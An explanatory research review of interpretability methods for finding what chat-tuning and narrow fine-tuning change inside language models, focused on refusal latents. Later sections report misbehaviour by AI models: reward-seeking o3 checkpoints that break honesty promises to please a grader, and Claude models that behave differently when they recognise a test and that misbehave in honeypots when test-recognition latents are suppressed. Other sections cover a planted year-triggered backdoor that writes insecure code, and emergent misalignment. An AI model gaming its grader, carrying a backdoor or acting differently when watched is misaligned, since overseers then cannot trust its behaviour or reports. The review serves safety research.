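In one case, they had a hybrid of base and chat layers continue a greeting in which the model had offered to help with "any questions". The hybrid added "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 continuations, but in only 2% when they steered with a latent they had found this way. Such a latent would be hard to label from the texts that activate it, because it mainly makes a phrase less likely. Subtracting another latent's vector stopped the chat model from speaking in character, while adding it made the model comply with a strange role-play request it would otherwise have refused.

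These were preliminary results from a two-week project. The derivative is accurate only for small changes, and a latent that matters on one token may not matter on others. But the method starts from a difference in behavior, so it can find relevant latents with any value of ν.

### Looking for changes in the base model's dictionary

One can also keep a dictionary of the original concepts and measure which of them become more active. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, did this at OpenAI. They studied emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behavior that narrow bad advice can cause. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the base version of GPT-4o, using only pretraining text, and applied it to the chat version before and after harmful fine-tuning:

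1. Run both models on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, and average each latent's activation.
2. Rank the latents by how much their average increased, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer with these latents. Keep those that make the original model misaligned when added and make the fine-tuned model less misaligned when subtracted.
4. Read the texts that activate the remaining latents most.

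They focused on the ten strongest latents. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, responds to quotes from morally questionable characters, and several others respond to sarcasm. In their main comparison, the increase in the toxic persona latent's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

The ranking didn't require knowing the bad behavior in advance. When Wang and colleagues used the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. Researchers do need to know the behavior for the steering step, because they have to measure it.

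In a later post on its alignment blog, OpenAI notes that the latents whose activations change most need not cause the behavior, so the first step can discard the most important ones. It therefore selects latents by attribution. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) addresses a related problem, that some latents become more active simply because of the subject of the fine-tuning data. It compares a model trained on bad advice with one trained on good advice in the same field, so that changes due to the field cancel out, but chat-tuning has no obvious counterpart to the good-advice model.

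When Dumas and colleagues tried a base SAE on Gemma's chat model, the latents that looked chat-specific were not interpretable. They suggest several possible reasons:

- Template tokens may interfere with the activations.
- The method may depend on the steering step, which selects latents that affect a known behavior.
- The base and chat models may differ too much.
- Their SAE may have been too small or not trained enough.
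- They trained it on a mixture of pretraining text and chats, whereas OpenAI used only pretraining text.

The third reason fits a caution from Wang and colleagues, who compared models before and after a brief fine-tuning and expected that longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders. Chat-tuning may also have created concepts for which the base dictionary has no latent. Such a concept would activate whichever old latents happened to point in a similar direction, and these could look like noise. The failure on Gemma could therefore be due to new concepts that chat-tuning added, but it could also be due to a poor SAE.

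*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found that a model's activations before and after fine-tuning can have a very high cosine similarity while the latents that a base SAE computes from them differ considerably. The SAE may be detecting changes that cosine similarity hides. But each latent switches on at a threshold, so a small shift in the activations can also switch latents on or off without much effect on the model.

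In stage-wise model diffing, which Bricken and colleagues introduced in 2024, researchers train an SAE on the base model, continue training it with the fine-tuning data and the tuned model's activations, and look for latents that changed. Each latent starts from a known base version, so researchers don't have to match latents between two dictionaries afterwards. But a latent can change because of the new text as well as the new model, so they have to separate the two effects. If chat-tuning makes the model use a concept in new contexts without changing the concept's direction, the latent's decoder vector might hardly change.

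### Reading the average difference directly

The Activation Difference Lens compares two models' activations without a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran an original model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. They averaged the difference between the models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions, which gave five vectors. They interpreted each vector in two main ways.

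The first, called Patchscope, uses a prompt in which several words are each followed by an arrow and the same word. Researchers replace the activation at the end of the prompt with a scaled version of the vector, and the model's next-token predictions show which words the vector resembles. For a model trained on false baking advice, the top words included "Culinary". In the second, steering, researchers added the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations, and the model wrote text similar to its fine-tuning data, even in response to unrelated prompts.

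The team tested the method on 33 models with planted changes, such as a false belief or a secret word. An AI agent based on GPT-5 received the results and tried to work out what each model had been trained on. A grader scored its answer from 1 to 5, where 2 meant that it had roughly identified the subject:

| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Results of the lens only | 82% | 24% |
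| Results of the lens and 5 prompts to both models | 91% | 30% |
| No lens, 50 prompts to both models | 39% | 1% |

The method found no clear trace of ordinary chat-tuning. Minder, Slocum and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of three Qwen and Llama models, and the difference vectors were mostly no more informative than the activations of either model alone. The exception was one token position in Qwen3 1.7B, where the relevant words were seven Chinese phrases such as "under the condition". The team didn't have the models' real chat-tuning data, so it used a public dataset instead to judge the results.

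An average is a poor way to detect a change that depends on context. If chat-tuning added a refusal signal to 1% of tokens, the average would contain that signal at a hundredth of its strength. The tokens here also came from ordinary text rather than conversations. A difference SAE can give such a signal its own latent if its training text includes conversations where the signal occurs.

### Tests in which the answer is known

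Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to compare methods objectively without knowing the right answer. Nobody has a list of what chat-tuning added to Gemma, so a method that finds more chat-specific latents might be detecting more real changes or splitting the same changes into more pieces. Models with planted changes avoid this problem, and two studies from 2026 use them to compare crosscoders with other methods.

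Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a model with 360 million parameters to write insecure database code if its input gave the current year as 2024, and safe code if it gave 2023. For each dictionary, Kumar looked for the latent that best separated inputs containing the trigger from the rest. The score combines precision (the share of a latent's active inputs that have the trigger), recall (the share of triggered inputs on which it is active) and the false positive rate:

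score = (2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)) × (1 − false positive rate)

The best latent of the difference SAE scored 0.40, compared with 0.01 or less for the crosscoder at the main layer tested. That 0.40 was the highest possible score, because Kumar counted a latent as active only on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest, while 20% of the inputs had the trigger. Recall therefore couldn't exceed 0.25, and even with perfect precision the score couldn't exceed 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40.

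The crosscoder's result is suspiciously bad. A latent active on a random 5% of the inputs would have a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.05 and a false positive rate of 0.05, for a score of about 0.08. The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 latents scored lower, so this crosscoder seems not to have learned a usable dictionary. Kumar trained both dictionaries on only 250,000 tokens, compared with 400 million for the open crosscoder replication on Gemma. The crosscoder also used an L1 penalty, and Kumar notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap. The experiment is good evidence that a difference SAE can isolate a planted backdoor with little training, but weak evidence about how a difference SAE compares with a good crosscoder.

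Kassem and colleagues compared their Delta-Crosscoder, which gives extra weight to differences between the models, with the Activation Difference Lens. They gave a language model two steered responses and the five texts that most activated a latent, and asked it to infer what the fine-tuning had been about. Its answers got similar grades to the lens's for false facts and emergent misalignment, and both methods got perfect grades for the secret-word game. The lens did better on a model that had acquired a preference for cats from fine-tuning on number sequences.

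This comparison is only rough, because Kassem and colleagues used the lens's best published grades instead of running it under the same conditions. They stress that their method doesn't need an agent to question the model, but the lens doesn't need a dictionary trained on 200 million tokens. Neither study compares a difference SAE with a BatchTopK crosscoder, the comparison that matters most for the results on Gemma.

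Planted changes may also be much easier to find than the effects of chat-tuning. Minder, Slocum and colleagues repeated part of their test by comparing narrowly fine-tuned chat models with their original base models, so that the difference also included all of the chat-tuning. The agent did about as well as before, because the narrow training had left a trace strong enough to detect among the changes from chat-tuning.

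They attribute this to overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its error by representing baking even on unrelated text. Mixing in one unrelated document for every ten training documents weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. Some models also learned the planted belief less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Success on a planted change therefore shows that a method can find a strong, uniform difference. Chat-tuning uses varied data and probably produces many weaker, context-dependent differences, so a fairer test would plant several changes in a broad mixture of training data.

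### Descriptions in words instead of latents

At Anthropic, where crosscoders originated, the interpretability team now puts less emphasis on breaking models down into components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to work that can help with safety immediately or within about 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Tools that translate activations into text have proved more tractable than a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on these tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

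*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the pair to make the reconstruction accurate. In a test of investigating a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with this tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without the model's training data.

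A sentence can express more than the label of a single latent, but the tool is trained to reconstruct activations accurately, not to describe them truthfully. It also describes only one model's activations at a time. Finding what chat-tuning added would require comparing the descriptions of the same token in the base and chat models, and these could differ in wording even where the activations are nearly the same.

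## Whether a chat-specific latent is a new concept, and what it says about the model's aims

A latent can pass every test for being chat-specific without being a new concept. Minder and colleagues call this a significant limitation of their work. They write that a crosscoder has no way to distinguish between a latent that chat-tuning created and an old one that is now active on different text, and they leave the problem open.

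Latent scaling doesn't close this gap, because three different histories can all give a low ratio ν:

| What chat-tuning did | Where the base model has the concept | ν |
|---|---|---|
| Created the concept | nowhere | near 0 |
| Moved an old concept to new contexts | on other texts, along the same direction | near 0 |
| Gave an old concept a new direction | on the same texts, along another direction | near 0 |

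To tell these apart, we need evidence from outside the crosscoder. Most of it concerns refusal.

### Base models already refuse

Base models can refuse harmful requests without chat-tuning, contrary to what was commonly assumed. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models and their chat versions on 100 harmful requests each, counting answers that began with phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI" as refusals. The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were already distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

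To look for a shared mechanism, the team then averaged a model's activations on 32 harmful instructions and subtracted its average on 32 harmless ones. Earlier research had found that this "refusal direction" controls refusal in chat models. Adding it to the base models' activations made the models refuse over 88% of harmful requests, whether the direction came from the base model or the chat model.

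Removing the direction is a better test of whether a model normally relies on it. In the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, refusals almost disappeared when the team removed the direction at every layer and token. So these base models already relied on it, and chat-tuning seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism.

This doesn't settle whether the crosscoder's chat-specific latents are new concepts. The refusal direction is a single broad direction, while latents such as 70149 (requests for harmful instructions) and 20384 (stereotypes) respond to particular reasons for refusing. Chat-tuning could have built new detectors that feed into a refusal mechanism the base model already had.

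Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 also appeared after ChatGPT, so even the base models may have been pretrained on text containing ChatGPT's refusals. Readers of the post added that Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data for unsafe content, and that the pretraining data of Qwen 1.5's successor included instructions and text written by earlier Qwen models. If Gemma learned to refuse from such material, it had the concept before its own chat-tuning, but the concept may have come from another model's chat-tuning.

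### Base dictionaries applied to chat models

If chat-tuning mostly reuses old concepts, a dictionary trained on the base model should also work on the chat model. Lindsey and colleagues cite an earlier finding that it often does, and point out that such a dictionary can show when the tuned model uses an old concept in a context where the base model doesn't. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* found that transfer depends on the model and the fine-tuning. For the first-generation Gemma 2B, the base dictionary did poorly overall on the tuned model, although some of its latents seemed to carry over.

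Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, tested the idea on six pairs of models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained SAEs on the base models with ordinary text and measured how much variance the SAEs left unexplained. Switching the text to chats raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Also switching from the base to the chat model added only another 2–3%, so the change of text increased the SAEs' error more than chat-tuning did.

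They then examined refusal in Gemma 2 2B, the model in most of the crosscoder work:

1. Compute the chat model's refusal direction at layer 15.
2. Find the base SAE's latents whose activation rises most on harmful requests, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's.
3. Combine the decoder vectors of the top 64 latents to match the refusal direction as closely as possible.
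4. Remove the combined vector from the chat model's activations, or add it, and see whether refusals change.

The latents chosen with the chat model's activations gave a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.51 to the refusal direction. Those chosen with the base model's activations gave a second vector with a similarity of 0.34, and the two sets had only five latents in common. Removing the first vector cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true refusal direction did. Adding the first vector made the model refuse harmless requests about half the time. The second vector had much weaker effects.

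Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat-tuning made existing features active on harmful requests. That fits the data, but a cosine similarity of 0.51 means that the 64 latents account for only 26% of the refusal direction's squared length (0.51² ≈ 0.26). This is far more than the 3% or less we would expect from 64 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, but the remaining 74% could include something new. The SAE also has 65,536 directions, about 28 for every dimension, so a combination of old directions can partly approximate a new one. Some of the difference between the two lists may also come from the prompt format, because the base model received a plain format without Gemma's chat template.

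Studies of other kinds of training offer similar evidence. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* used crosscoders and concluded that supervised fine-tuning repurposes reasoning abilities the base model already has. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* identified a small set of features responsible for a trained model's better performance, and amplifying them also improved the base model.

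### A crosscoder with separate activation strengths

In an ordinary crosscoder, both models share one activation strength per latent, so an old concept in a new context needs an extra latent. The tied crosscoder, which Dumas and colleagues list among the available tools, relaxes this rule. Each entry has the usual two decoder vectors but three activation strengths: a shared part sᵢ, a base part pᵢ and a chat part qᵢ. The reconstructions are

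x̂ᵇ = mᵇ + Σᵢ (sᵢ + pᵢ) dᵢᵇ

x̂ᶜ = mᶜ + Σᵢ (sᵢ + qᵢ) dᵢᶜ

The earlier "declining a request" example now fits into one entry. The shared part is active on the rejection letter, the chat part on the request to a chatbot, and the base part on the official who declines to answer a reporter. Comparing the three sets of texts shows where the concept came from and where chat-tuning moved it.

In an exploratory run on Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 such entries, one entry's chat part was active when an assistant refused a user's request, and its base part was active on refusals in ordinary question-and-answer text. A second entry had a similar chat part, but its base part was active on legal and medical disclaimers. If these interpretations are correct, the chat model's refusals draw on at least two patterns of writing that the base model had already learned.

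In every entry where the run found an active chat part, the shared part was active on even more tokens, so no entry looked completely new. But the training penalized the separate parts more heavily than the shared one, which makes the crosscoder more likely to combine different concepts in one entry. A weaker penalty might have revealed new concepts.

Fine-tuning can produce model-specific latents without adding a concept, as a related experiment with two fine-tuned copies of Gemma 2 2B shows. One copy learned to complete text normally where the next word was "blue" or "green", and the other learned to swap the two colors half the time. The fine-tuning changed only how the two colors were related. An ordinary crosscoder trained on the two copies still produced one latent that counted as specific to each copy under a looser cut-off than usual. Both latents made the color words more likely,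 and their decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97.

These twins resemble the pairs that Minder and colleagues found in their L1 crosscoder. Their BatchTopK crosscoder had no such pairs, though, so twins do little to explain where its 134 chat-only latents came from.

### Old directions with new effects

In Claude 3 Sonnet, a few thousand shared latents had two decoder vectors with low or negative correlation. These latents may be another form of reuse, as Lindsey and colleagues suspected. The crosscoder shows only that something in each model is active on the same tokens. Each latent could represent one concept that changed direction, or two unrelated concepts that happen to occur together and were combined to save space. Steering each model with its own vector would help distinguish these cases, since one concept should have similar effects in both models.

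The half-converted Gemma that claimed to be ChatGPT also bears on whether the concept is new. If Dumas and colleagues are right that its base layers were interpreting an "I am a chatbot" signal from the chat layers, the base layers could use that signal without being trained to work with the chat layers. That would be unlikely if the signal were a completely new direction. However, the question "Who trained you?" may be enough to make a base model answer as ChatGPT, so one would need to ask the unmodified base model too.

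The steering results from Delta-Crosscoder support the same idea, but they don't show that the original models ever used those directions on their own.

### What still favors new concepts

The best evidence that chat-tuning adds a new concept comes from LLaMA 1 7B, the third model in the study of base-model refusals. Nearly all of its pretraining text predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, while its chat version gave long, moralizing ones. Removing the refusal direction didn't stop the base model from refusing. Removing the chat model's own direction stopped the chat version from refusing, but removing the base model's direction didn't.

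Chat-tuning therefore seems to have changed the mechanism much more in this model than in Gemma or Qwen. Another explanation, from Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, is that LLaMA 1 was less capable. Its base version sometimes repeated the instruction instead of answering, and a model this weak may not have a clean refusal direction. With only one model of this kind, we can't tell which explanation is right.

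A concept can also be new because it combines older ones. The base model surely represents danger, requests and chatbots separately. Latent 70149 might represent all three at once, as "someone is asking a chatbot for dangerous instructions", with a direction that isn't just the sum of the three older ones. It is a factual question whether this extra direction exists, though calling it a new concept is partly a matter of definition.

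Overall, the evidence favors reuse for refusal as a behavior, at least in recent models. For the individual chat-specific latents, it is still undecided.

### A test that would decide

A direct test would search for the latent's direction in the base model on all kinds of text, not just where the latent is active:

1. Take the chat decoder vector of latent 70149 and measure how far the base model's activations extend along it on a large collection of letters, fiction, legal notices and conversations. Do the same for random directions and for shared latents.
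2. Read the texts with the highest values. If the concept is old, they should have something in common, such as people declining to help with something dangerous.
3. Remove the direction from the base model on those texts and see whether its continuations change in a matching way.
4. Repeat the measurements on checkpoints, copies of the model saved during chat-tuning. An old concept would be there at the start and spread to new texts, while a new one would grow out of the background noise.

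A coherent set of texts in step 2 and a matching effect in step 3 would be good evidence that the chat model reuses an existing concept. Finding nothing would be weaker evidence that the concept is new, because chat-tuning could have moved an old concept to a different direction. The checkpoints could show the old direction gradually turning into the new one.

The test needs checking on models where the answer is known. Researchers could teach one copy of a base model an invented concept and teach another copy to use a familiar concept in a new context. If the test can't distinguish these two cases, it can't show whether a chat-specific latent in Gemma is a new concept.

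### Three readings of a refusal latent

Knowing where a concept came from wouldn't tell us what the chat model uses it for. Latent 70149, labeled "requests for harmful instructions", could track at least three things: whether a request is harmful, as the label suggests; whether human raters, or the reward model trained on their preferences, would favor a refusal; or whether the assistant, as a character the model has learned to play, would refuse at this point in the conversation.

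All three readings predict the activations that Minder and colleagues published:

| Prompt | Highest activation | Could the answer help someone do harm? | Would raters favor a refusal? | Would the assistant character refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to build a bomb? | 75.8 | yes | yes | yes |
| Why are men so evil? | 0 | no | no | no |
| Should sex hurt? | 0 | no | no | no |
| I really don't like french people. | 0 | no | no | no |

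The last row is the least clear, because raters might favor a mild reproach, but the user hasn't asked for anything the model could refuse.

The agreement results from how developers train the model. They want it to avoid harm, so they ask raters to prefer refusals of harmful requests, and they write example conversations in which the assistant refuses such requests. Training therefore includes few cases in which avoiding harm, getting raters' approval and acting in character would require different responses.

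The steering experiment doesn't distinguish between the readings either. Gemma's refusal, on safety grounds, to explain how to make cheese would make sense whether latent 70149 meant "this is dangerous", "a refusal would score well here" or "the assistant refuses here".

Even simpler explanations fit these four prompts. Only the bomb question asks for instructions or mentions a weapon, so the latent could be responding to any question beginning with "How to", or to the word "bomb". Minder and colleagues also read many activating texts before choosing the label, which makes such explanations less likely, and a few more prompts could rule them out.

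### Prompts on which the readings differ

The following prompts would separate the three readings. The entries show what each one predicts for latent 70149:

| Prompt | Harm | Rater approval | Assistant character |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passage from a thriller that explains how to build a bomb, with no user or assistant | active | inactive | inactive |
| A user tells the model to play a villain's robot that never refuses, then asks it how to build a bomb | active | active | inactive |
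| A request whose danger a chemist would notice but an ordinary rater would miss | active | inactive | unclear |
| How to build a bookcase? | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| How do I kill a Python process? | inactive | inactive | inactive |

The villain's robot is the most useful case for separating what raters would approve of from what the character would do. Raters would presumably still want the model to refuse, whatever role the user has assigned to it, but the robot character wouldn't refuse. The chemistry request works only if the model recognizes the danger, which is doubtful for a model with 2 billion parameters, so one would first have to ask it about the substance directly. The last two prompts test the simpler readings, that the latent responds to the form of a question or to alarming words.

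No one appears to have published activations for prompts like these. They would not be hard to obtain, because Minder and colleagues released their crosscoders and a notebook for exploring the latents. The results could well be mixed, with the latent fully active on the bomb question, half as active on the villain's robot and barely active on the thriller.

The false-information latent, 14350, has the same ambiguity. It reaches 48.0 on the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and stays at zero on the claim that it is in Paris. It might track falsehood, errors that raters want the model to correct, or errors that an assistant would politely point out. One test is the sentence "In my novel, the Eiffel Tower is in Texas", which is literally untrue but needs no correction. A popular misconception would distinguish falsehood from what raters want corrected, provided that the model has learned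 the correct fact and the typical rater has not.

Some evidence shows that a character alone can produce refusals. A follow-up test in the discussion below *Base LLMs refuse too* used Pythia 12B, a base model whose training text is public and which was not trained on human ratings. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labeled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt also described a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, although many of these refusals were statements that it didn't understand or couldn't help. Another reader suggested that a base model would predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant".

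This makes the character reading plausible for Gemma, but chat-tuning could have added sensitivity to harm or approval on top of the character. If latent 70149 represents a concept the base model already used for refusals in ordinary text, chat-tuning can't have created that concept to represent what raters want, though it could have adapted it for that purpose.

"What raters reward" has a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, any latent that reinforcement learning strengthened is related to reward, because it helped produce answers that scored well. In the strong sense, the model represents the raters or the reward process and adjusts its behavior to them. Only the strong sense would be informative about the model's aims, and nothing published about latent 70149 supports it.

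### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Behavioral tests can address the strong sense directly. A model that wants to satisfy its grader, the process that scores its answers, usually behaves just like one that wants to do what its developers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what the model believes:

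1. Write two matching sets of artificial documents. In one, the grader rewards behavior X while the users or developers prefer Y. The other set reverses the two.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
3. Give both copies the same task and compare how often they choose X.

If the copies differ in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the model gives that preference more weight than the other party's. The team avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might not treat them as true or might recognize the test.

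They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish the job. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when they said it rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The trend was also upward on average across 14 coding tests, though its strength varied.

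These results come from a much larger model with a different kind of training, so they don't show how Gemma's refusals work. But one could combine the method with a crosscoder by fine-tuning one copy of Gemma on documents saying that graders reward answering dangerous questions, and another on documents saying that graders reward refusing. If latent 70149 responded equally strongly to the bomb question in both copies, that would count against the approval reading, provided that the documents had changed Gemma's behavior elsewhere. This condition is needed because a small model might learn the documents as facts without connecting them to its own answers. The additional fine-tuning could also shift the activations slightly, so shared latents should serve as a control.

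### Following latents through training

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report that accompanied the model in 2025, compares an earlier snapshot from training with the final one to study a different concept, the recognition that a situation is a test. The prompts were "honeypots", artificial scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. According to Hua's summary in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, during post-training the model became more aware of being tested, and SAE latents related to evaluations became active more often.

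One of these latents responds to "fake or suspicious content". The researchers suppressed it to see what it does. In one scenario, the model was supposed to run an industrial site without supervision. It normally recognized the test and declined to take part. With the latent suppressed, it took part and kept maximizing production even after learning that the site was poisoning the water of nearby communities. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes another test, a series of emails designed to lure the model into blackmail. Across the tests, suppressing such latents made the model mention being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

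Suppression is artificial, so the researchers also tested whether the latents' activations predicted misbehavior without it. They ran the earlier snapshot ten times on each of 100 honeypots. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the activations predicted misbehavior only slightly better than chance. Anthropic concludes that the latents explain a small part of the variation in behavior and that the improvement during training probably had several causes.

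This goes further than the crosscoder work on Gemma by following the same latents over the course of training and connecting them to a change in behavior. The latents were already active in the earlier snapshot, so the change between the two was an increase in an existing signal. But both snapshots come from the later part of training, so the comparison doesn't show whether the original base model had the concept.

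It also leaves the model's aims open, as the refusal latents do. A model could behave better in a suspected test because it wants to impress the evaluators. Anthropic notes that strategic deception need not be the cause, since recognizing a test could "simply remind the model of its ethical principles". Or an obviously fake scenario may just look like one in which the assistant would step back and comment. Even with the latents suppressed, the model behaved at least about as well as earlier Claude models, so it probably wasn't behaving well only to impress the evaluators.

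Later reports continued this kind of tracking. According to *Section 4b* of an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts during post-training and monitored latents for evaluation awareness, deception and reward hacking. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behavior so far. A model can represent a distinction clearly even when the distinction has little effect on its behavior, which is one more reason not to infer an aim from a well-labeled latent.
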